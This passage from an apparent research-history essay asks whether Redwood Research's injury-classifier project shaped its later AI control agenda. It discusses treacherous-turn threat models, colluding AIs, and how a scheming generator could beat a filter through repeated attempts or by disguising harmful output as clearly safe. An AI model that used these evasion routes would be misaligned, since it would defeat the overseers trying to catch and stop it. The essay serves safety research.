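That decision could have affected how Redwood answered Cotra's question. Somebody who believes that adversarial training can make an AI almost perfectly reliable has an obvious way to align AI right now, by training it until nobody can make it fail. By 2023 Redwood had spent well over a year trying versions of that plan and had not come close. If Greenblatt and Shlegeris ruled it out for that reason, the classifier's failure would have pushed them towards measures that work even if training does not. This is probably the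 best argument for the motivational claim, but Greenblatt did not describe ruling out adversarial training or any other method. He said only that the measures they could lay out clearly were mostly of another kind. Someone with no experience of the injury project could also have doubted in 2023 that any training method was ready.

The classifier may also have led to control by teaching Redwood to prefer smaller projects. Shlegeris wished that Redwood had begun with something that took a month, and control was a much smaller project than the classifier, without a large team of contractors. But this lesson is about how to do research, and it would have applied just as well to a short project on adversarial training. Redwood could also have learned it from its interpretability work, where Shlegeris thought the team should have begun with the simplest experiments. He attributed the speed of the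 control project to luck in finding a setting that was so easy to study, not to better planning. Greenblatt also credited having a few people who took charge of everything.

The people who knew the classifier best had left, so shared staff are weaker evidence than usual that one project influenced the next. Only Shlegeris and Greenblatt clearly connect the two projects, and Greenblatt's connection is through the theory of relaxed adversarial training, since he arrived several months after the classifier project began. Greenblatt also did most of the planning. If disappointment with the classifier influenced control, it probably did so mainly through Shlegeris, who had been asking the question behind control since the year the classifier project started.

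### The case against it

The continued commitment to adversarial training in 2022 is evidence that Redwood didn't simply look for something else because the classifier had failed. The team planned to continue the work, and in August Ziegler told Filan that Redwood was starting to hire more seriously again and invited listeners to apply. But Ziegler was speaking as the head of the adversarial training team, and Redwood's leaders may already have been less keen on the approach.

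The gap of eight or nine months is a weaker objection, since that is not very long for an organization to change its mind, especially if it spent several of those months on follow-up experiments. Redwood's work in the meantime matters more. When adversarial training went badly, Redwood already had interpretability to fall back on, and when interpretability went badly too, it tried other ways of using model internals. It did not turn directly to control in either case.

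Interpretability is also easier to connect with AI control than the classifier is. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that poor results made them ask what their interpretability research would ultimately be useful for. This led them to look for problems where model internals offered a clear advantage, and to compare complicated methods with simple ones. So they were already working backwards from future dangers to present research when Cotra asked what they would do if they had to align AI immediately. Their account includes each of these steps, but no similar series of steps from the classifier to control.

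Shlegeris also said that Redwood should have thought harder about how AI would develop and what the safety plan should be, instead of doing interpretability. He thought it would then have realised some things sooner and done quite different work. If he is right, Redwood could have reached something like its later position much earlier, without either disappointment, by thinking about the question he was already giving talks on. But ideas often look easier to reach in hindsight, and the question had been available since 2021 without leading Redwood to that position.

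### Why did the question catch on in 2023?

Shlegeris does not know why the discussion with Cotra was more productive than the earlier ones. He said only that "for whatever reason" they found it particularly interesting this time. The question had hardly changed, so changed circumstances probably explain the difference.

The most obvious difference is Greenblatt, who was not at Redwood for most of 2021 and had time in 2023 to work on one question for months. He had this time largely because interpretability had lost its appeal and the projects that followed it had not grown into anything bigger. The end of adversarial training had freed other people, but they left. AI had also improved a lot since 2021, which may have made it feel more urgent to plan for aligning it right now, although neither man gave this as a reason.

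The classifier may also have contributed by making Redwood more wary of ambitious research. Redwood had aimed for near-perfect reliability and a real understanding of how models work, and had fallen well short of both. Shlegeris says that Redwood now looks for fairly easy, doable things that might not get done. Greenblatt worries that they have overcorrected and no longer attempt enough ambitious research. Since both efforts fell short, it would be surprising if the classifier had played no part in this change. But when Shlegeris talks about the drawbacks of ambitious research, his example is interpretability.

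### How much does their silence prove?

The classifier's failure was probably not one of Shlegeris and Greenblatt's main reasons for taking up control, since they did not mention the classifier when they explained where control came from. They had discussed it at length earlier in the conversation, and they were not protecting Redwood's reputation, since they freely described bad decisions, wasted work and staff leaving.

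Silence about the classifier is decent evidence that it was not a main reason for the move to AI control, but almost no evidence against a minor influence. Suppose the classifier was equally likely to have been a main reason or no reason at all. If they would have had a 70 per cent chance of mentioning a main reason, and would not have mentioned the classifier if it was no reason, their silence lowers the probability that it was a main reason from 50 per cent to about 23 per cent. If the choice is instead between a minor influence and none, and they would have had only a 10 per cent chance of mentioning a minor influence, their silence lowers its probability from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend much on the exact figures.

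The omission also comes from a conversation between only two people. Both men worked on interpretability, and Greenblatt missed the start of the injury project, so they would naturally have more to say about interpretability, whatever its real importance. Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team, and Thomas, who as chief executive made most hiring and growth decisions with Shlegeris, did not take part.

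Their memories are also imperfect. Shlegeris thought he and Greenblatt had worked together for about four years, and Greenblatt corrected this to three and a half. Shlegeris said they had learned in early 2023 to compare everything with simple methods, but Greenblatt thought this might have happened slightly later. Shlegeris said of the decision to work on interpretability, "I don't know what we were thinking at the time." An AI also edited the transcript for clarity, and the two men only spot-checked it, so a small difference in wording is weak evidence.

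These errors wouldn't change the general order of events, but they make explanations of motive less reliable. People tend to remember a meeting that started something better than a gradual loss of confidence. They may remember Cotra's question but forget a growing suspicion that training would never be reliable enough, or think they had always believed it.

There is stronger evidence that the classifier's failure led Redwood to stop doing adversarial training than that it led Redwood to start working on control. The failure may have made control more attractive to Shlegeris, but the disappointment with interpretability came later, affected both of the people who developed control, and freed Greenblatt to work on it. Notes from the planning months of 2023 could change this assessment, particularly if they show that Greenblatt or Shlegeris rejected adversarial training because of the classifier's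 failure.

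## Which of control's ideas came before, during and after the classifier project?

Most of control's ideas are older than the classifier project. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published about nine years before the project began, examined ways of controlling an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the name "capability control" for methods that limit what an AI can do, as opposed to methods that shape its goals.

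Two other works appeared while Redwood was still working on the classifier. Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in December 2021, about four months into the project. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) appeared near the project's end and described what a careful company could do with little time and imperfect tools.

The table gives an early written statement of each of six ideas central to control. Someone may have stated any of them earlier, so each date is the latest the idea could have begun.

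| Idea | Early written statement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may deliberately evade safeguards | Bostrom, 2014 | Before the project |
| A red team judges safety | Christiano, 2016 | Before the project |
| A cheap filter stands in for costly review | Redwood Research, September 2021 | At its start |
| Developers trade safety against usefulness | Bostrom, 2014 | Before the project |
| A system can be safe though its AI is misaligned | *Thinking inside the box*, 2012 | Before the project |
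| Plans should assume imperfect tools and limited resources | Shlegeris, December 2021, in part; Karnofsky, August 2022 | During the project |

All six ideas first appeared before or during the project. In 2023 Redwood combined them, explicitly assuming that the AIs were conspiring against the people using them. Shlegeris also recalled that the purpose of much safety research had been unclear until then. He and Greenblatt thought that people often confused techniques meant to stop an AI from becoming misaligned with techniques meant to work even if it is.

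### The ideas Redwood started with

The idea that an AI might evade safeguards on purpose was known before Redwood's classifier project. Bostrom wrote about a "treacherous turn" in 2014, seven years before Christiano used the phrase for the danger that the project addressed.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris applied this to ten clever people checking a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden dangers. He argued that the AI would probably find something harmful that they missed. It would not help that only a tiny share of its possible actions would be disastrous, because the AI would be looking for exactly those actions.

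Shlegeris argued that training is different because the training process is not aimed at producing a misaligned AI. If half the models it might produce are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is 50 per cent. He had confused the two cases himself until shortly before he wrote the post. The distinction helps explain control, which deals with the case where training has already gone wrong and a hostile AI is choosing its actions.

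The plan also included using a red team to judge safety from the beginning. In Christiano's 2016 proposal, a car could drive for real only after an adversary had repeatedly failed to make it cause a catastrophe. Redwood Research's first goal, set in September 2021, was similar in that nobody should be able to find a prompt that gave the filtered system a noticeable chance of describing an injury. Once the team knew of no more failures, it planned to offer outsiders a bounty for finding one.

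The project was based on the idea of a filter that takes few resources to run. Shlegeris described it when the team had been working for less than two months and had no results to report. The general idea is older than the project, since spam filters already did the same job for people who had no time to read every email.

Bostrom had already described the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. He argued that an AI with too few limits on its abilities might find a way around them, while one with too many would be just ordinary software. Redwood's contribution was to measure this tradeoff by asking raters whether they preferred filtered or unfiltered stories.

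The measurement taught the team something that the general idea does not. Shlegeris reported that fewer than 1 per cent of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury. Measuring quality on random excerpts therefore mostly tests whether the filter does well where it has almost nothing to do. He also noticed that whenever the classifier would accept the unfiltered sentence, that sentence and the filtered one could just as easily have been swapped, so neither has an advantage. If a is the share of first proposals that the classifier accepts, and q is how often raters prefer the filtered sentence when it rejects the first proposal, the average preference rate is

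Q = a/2 + (1 − a)q.

In Redwood's main test, the final classifier accepted about 74 per cent of sentences. If the same share applied in the quality test, Q could not have fallen below 37 per cent, however bad the replacements were. The measured 49.4 per cent would then mean that raters preferred the replacement about 48 per cent of the time when the filter rejected the original sentence. This calculation is not Redwood's. Filtering reduced quality only slightly even in those cases, but the average alone would not have shown this.

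### Safe without being aligned

An oracle can do harm only through its answers, whatever its goals are. This is a simple version of the idea that a system might be safe even if its AI is misaligned. *Thinking inside the box* found considerable difficulties even with this narrow approach. Bostrom later called capability control at best a temporary and auxiliary measure, because people would eventually need AIs with acceptable aims.

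Karnofsky applied the idea to an ordinary company. He said it should look for weaknesses in its computer security and in its staff's ability to resist manipulation, partly to reduce the damage if some of its AIs turned out to be misaligned. It should give AIs no more freedom than they need. For example, it could ask an AI for a readable guide to developing a technology instead of having the AI develop and manufacture it. It could also have AIs with different abilities and incentives check one another.

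Karnofsky worried that the AIs might collude. An AI that noticed a dangerous plan might keep quiet because it expected the AIs that took over to reward it later. He suggested giving the AIs different information so that they could not easily coordinate. He did not think these checks had to be perfect, since even a small increase in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less worthwhile.

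In an early 2023 talk, published as *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris said more bluntly that people might be fine even if they deployed AIs that wanted to kill them, "as long as they empirically fail to do so". He compared this to the position of unpopular rulers, who often stay in power by making it hard for their enemies to organise. Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, had made him more optimistic because it seemed unable to keep up a deception for long.

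The talk probably came a few months before the planning exercise with Greenblatt that led to the control paper. In a note added to the published transcript, Shlegeris wrote that he and Greenblatt, with some help from Thomas, had recently been working on a fuller plan. So he had already accepted that a hostile AI might be usable when they generalised their list of measures into control.

In the talk he acknowledged "cribbing heavily" from Karnofsky's writings, and thanked Ajeya Cotra and Greenblatt for conversations. This is better evidence than a later recollection, and it connects the idea with Karnofsky and other colleagues rather than with the classifier. But acknowledgements rarely mention the speaker's own earlier projects, so the classifier's absence is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

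Shlegeris did not think such a plan would make AI safe in the ordinary sense. The plan was for developers already in terrible circumstances. In his note, he estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed a plan like this and deployed very powerful AI within ten years. He called that risk unacceptable and regretted how relaxed he had sounded.

### Planning with imperfect tools

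Assuming bad conditions can serve two purposes, one of which Shlegeris explained in 2021 by analogy with cryptography. Cryptographers may assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is seldom true. A method that keeps communication private even then will also work in easier conditions. If they can't find one, they learn that they have to keep the eavesdropper out by other means.

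People working on relaxed adversarial training made a similar assumption, that they would have no interpretability tools at all. They didn't believe this, but they wanted a very general method that would not depend on such tools, and the assumption forced them to look for one.

Karnofsky wanted to work out how to manage without such a solution. His essay concerns a fictional company called Magma, which could within a year build AI powerful enough to transform the world. It has between six months and two years to take precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such an AI. Using its own AI might cause a catastrophe, but if Magma does nothing, a less careful company might cause one instead. Magma therefore has to choose among imperfect measures and decide how much to spend on each.

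Adversarial training was one of these measures, and Karnofsky was very unsure how much it would help. However much Magma spent on searching for ever stranger inputs, a sufficiently capable AI might still realise that the situations in which it had been punished were tests, and that it could now misbehave in the real world. He also suggested audits in which Magma would put a hundred times the usual effort into examining some code that had passed its normal checks.

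Shlegeris used the same fictional company, Magma, in his 2023 talk. He assumed that Magma could get by being somewhat less efficient than its rivals, and asked how it should use this slack. It could use weaker models, pay for more testing, or require its AIs to explain their reasoning more clearly. It could also keep the AIs away from the most dangerous decisions, such as those about launching nuclear weapons, even if letting the AIs make them would save a million dollars. Magma has to divide limited money among many such measures, whereas the team on the injury project had mainly one trade-off to adjust, the classifier's threshold.

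Karnofsky based his essay largely on conversations with Christiano, Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman. The sixth idea therefore developed among people close to Redwood during the classifier project, but they were thinking about a hypothetical company, not the classifier.

### One filter or a whole arrangement

The injury classifier had to be nearly infallible because it was the only safeguard between the story generator and the reader. Ziegler and colleagues expected adversarial training to help make it that reliable if the attacks covered the possible catastrophes well enough. Control relies on several safeguards and involves estimating how much harm an AI could do if some of them failed.

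A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. When the injury classifier rejected a sentence, the system simply drew another, up to 100 times. That is reasonable if the generator is innocent. But suppose a hostile generator writes nothing except disguised injuries, and the classifier misses 1 per cent of them, independently each time. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

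1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

To reduce this chance to 1 per cent by improving the classifier alone, the team would have to cut its miss rate to about one in 10,000. The team could get the same result with the original classifier if staff investigated the first rejection, recognised it as an attack and shut the generator down. The generator would then have to succeed on its first attempt, and it would have only a 1 per cent chance of doing so.

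Staff would have trouble telling an attack from a false alarm. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, so a million of them would produce about 245,000 false alarms. Checking them all would cost around $80,000 at the price Redwood paid for labels. An organization that could not afford this would have to choose which alarms to check, and an attacker would try to make its attacks resemble the kinds that went unchecked.

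Control makes it less important for any one filter to be nearly perfect, but stopping the AI after one success does not help if that success is enough to destroy everything. In that case, developers need some part of the arrangement to be extremely reliable, or they have to keep the AI out of situations where it could do that much harm.

### What the engineering taught the team

When Redwood first reported its results in May 2022, the team wrote that it was surprised by how much "a concrete engineering project" had helped it think through conceptual questions. This is the best evidence from the time that control's ideas grew out of practical work. The team gave three examples, one of which is close to the distinction between preventing misalignment and coping with it.

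By May 2022 the team had decided that its planned second step, training a generator that needed no filter, was not very important, because its main benefit was saving computation. Developers could probably get most of that saving more easily by training the generator with normal methods until the classifier accepted 99.9 per cent of its output, then continuing to filter. The system would then need only about 1.001 attempts per sentence on average. Developers could also build the classifier into the generator's own network, so that running it took almost no extra computation.

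The practical work led the team to prefer a generator with a permanent check on it to one that would behave well unchecked. Reaching that conclusion in 2022 would have made it natural to think in 2023 about safeguards that work regardless of the AI's goals.

But the team's reasons had to do with cost rather than distrust of the generator. If the generator were scheming, putting the classifier inside the same network would be risky, because the classifier would share its workings with the model it was judging. The team had not built the combined model, and it later added a note that these questions were subtler than it had thought and that it no longer completely stood by its answers.

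Another example was the decision to let attackers write any continuation they liked. The team gave both a practical reason for this and one about hostile AI. The practical convenience may have helped the team see something about hostile AI, or the team may already have feared hostile AI and been glad that the convenient choice suited that concern.

The remaining example was the argument against training a model to attack the classifier. In September 2021, Shlegeris had described a general form of it as a kind of "no free lunch" theorem, which he admitted had repeatedly tripped him up. Any method that finds texts the classifier is likely to misjudge could also improve the filter in use. For instance, if the classifier has rejected 99 continuations of a passage and accepts the hundredth, that acceptance may be unusually likely to be a mistake. People could use this to find mistakes, but they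 could also use it to improve the filter, by making it stricter after each rejection.

He thought labelling texts that only just passed the filter was definitely an effective way to find mistakes. Suppose the filter accepts any text it rates at least 99 per cent likely to be safe, and its estimates are accurate. Texts rated 99.1 per cent contain an injury 0.9 per cent of the time, and texts rated 99.9 per cent only 0.1 per cent of the time. A labeller will therefore find nine times as many mistakes per text among the borderline ones.

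The team learned from this work how to use scarce human attention, and control faces the same shortage. But anyone applying the two pieces of advice to control would have had to rethink them, because both depend on the models being honest. If the model best able to recognise a danger is a schemer, developers can't simply use it as the filter, because it may not report the danger. A schemer that knew people checked borderline texts would also try to make its harmful texts look clearly safe.

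The attacks may have taught the team a more general lesson, that a filter with an excellent average record can still be easy to break. The team may have taken this more seriously than someone who read it in a table, because they had spent months trying to prevent it.

Shlegeris's views changed over this period. In December 2021 he wrote that people facing a hostile AI had to search hard for systems they could strongly argue were infallible. He also thought that blocking only some of the ways a misaligned AI could get through training was not much progress. In early 2023 he had no such system to offer and thought an imperfect set of obstacles might be enough. He illustrated the new attitude with an ugly solution for packing 17 equal squares into a larger one, with some of them at odd angles. He regretted having expected something neater.

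The classifier fell short between those two statements, which fits the view that the experience changed Shlegeris's mind. But in the same period, Redwood's interpretability work also disappointed him, Karnofsky published the essay on Magma, and Microsoft released Bing Chat. In the talk, Shlegeris mentioned the essay and Bing Chat as influences or reasons for hope, and did not mention the classifier project.

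### One worry behind both projects

The injury project and control may be similar because both started from the same threat model, a stated account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and how. People at Redwood had this threat model, the treacherous turn, before they trained any classifier. Anyone who starts from it will worry about rare failures and want somebody to play the enemy, so the two projects would resemble each other even if nobody learned anything from the first.

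The threat model hardly changed between 2021 and 2023. In his talk, Shlegeris named two basic ways an ordinary training plan can fail, which are close to the two dangers Christiano described in 2021. He used Karnofsky's term "King Lear problem" for betrayal after training. In the play, Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him, and they then betray him.

Shlegeris's proposed response still included adversarial training with staged chances to seize power, much as Christiano had suggested. He thought this training was not guaranteed to work, because in theory it is easier to recognise a fake situation than to construct a convincing one. He therefore also wanted other measures, such as training AIs to report a takeover attempt when they noticed that they or their copies had begun one. His stated reason for not relying on adversarial training alone came from computer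 science theory, and he could have given it without seeing the injury results.

Karnofsky's essay offers a partial comparison. He began with much the same threat model, did not run Redwood's experiments, and arrived at the idea of overlapping, imperfect checks a year before Redwood began the control project. His main worry about adversarial training was that an AI would recognise the tests. The injury classifier could not do this, so he seems to have reached that doubt by argument. But he had served on Redwood's board and criticised its first report of the results, so he wasn't an independent observer and could have learned from the project without saying so.

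A shared threat model can explain why the two projects are similar, but it less easily explains why they differ. If the threat model was the same in 2021 and 2023, it cannot by itself explain why Redwood first wanted one nearly infallible filter and later an arrangement that could survive failures. Possible reasons for the change include disappointment with the classifier, better chatbots, disappointment with interpretability, and more time spent thinking about what a company would do.

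### How could anyone tell?

The slides from Shlegeris's 2021 talks would be especially useful. If slides from before the injury project show him already recommending limits on what AIs could do and accepting imperfect checks, he did not learn to think that way from the classifier. If they contain only methods meant to produce an aligned AI, and he added the other measures after the classifier's results, it is more likely that he learned from the project.

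Early notes on control could show whether anyone used a lesson from the injury project to make a particular choice. It would be strong evidence if someone had proposed in a note to stop an AI after its first detected attack because contractors had broken the classifier by trying repeatedly. A general remark that filters are imperfect would not be strong evidence, since people who had never heard of Redwood knew that.

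Shared oddities would also help show whether Redwood's early control work drew on the classifier project. Scholars look for shared mistakes when they want to know whether one manuscript was copied from another, because two scribes can easily agree on the correct text but are unlikely to make the same strange error independently. Here, the oddity might be an unusual way of choosing texts to check, or a mistaken assumption that made sense only for fan fiction. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance of finding such an oddity in the early control notes if Redwood had learned from the classifier, and a 1 per cent chance if it had not. Finding one would make the odds that it had learned from the classifier 20 times higher. A red team is almost equally likely in either case, so finding one in both projects changes the odds very little.

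Other groups could provide a further test. If researchers with the same threat model but no experience of attacking classifiers tended to combine control's ideas on their own, the experiments were probably unnecessary. If they mostly kept looking for one infallible method, while people who had seen a classifier fail moved to layered safeguards, the experience probably mattered. Karnofsky fits the first pattern, but he is only one person and has close ties to Redwood.

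Ziegler and Thomas could also describe what they thought they had learned from the project, and whether they had shared any of it before the 2023 planning. Their accounts would be most useful if they included something that Shlegeris and Greenblatt have not said in public, and if a dated message or draft confirmed it.
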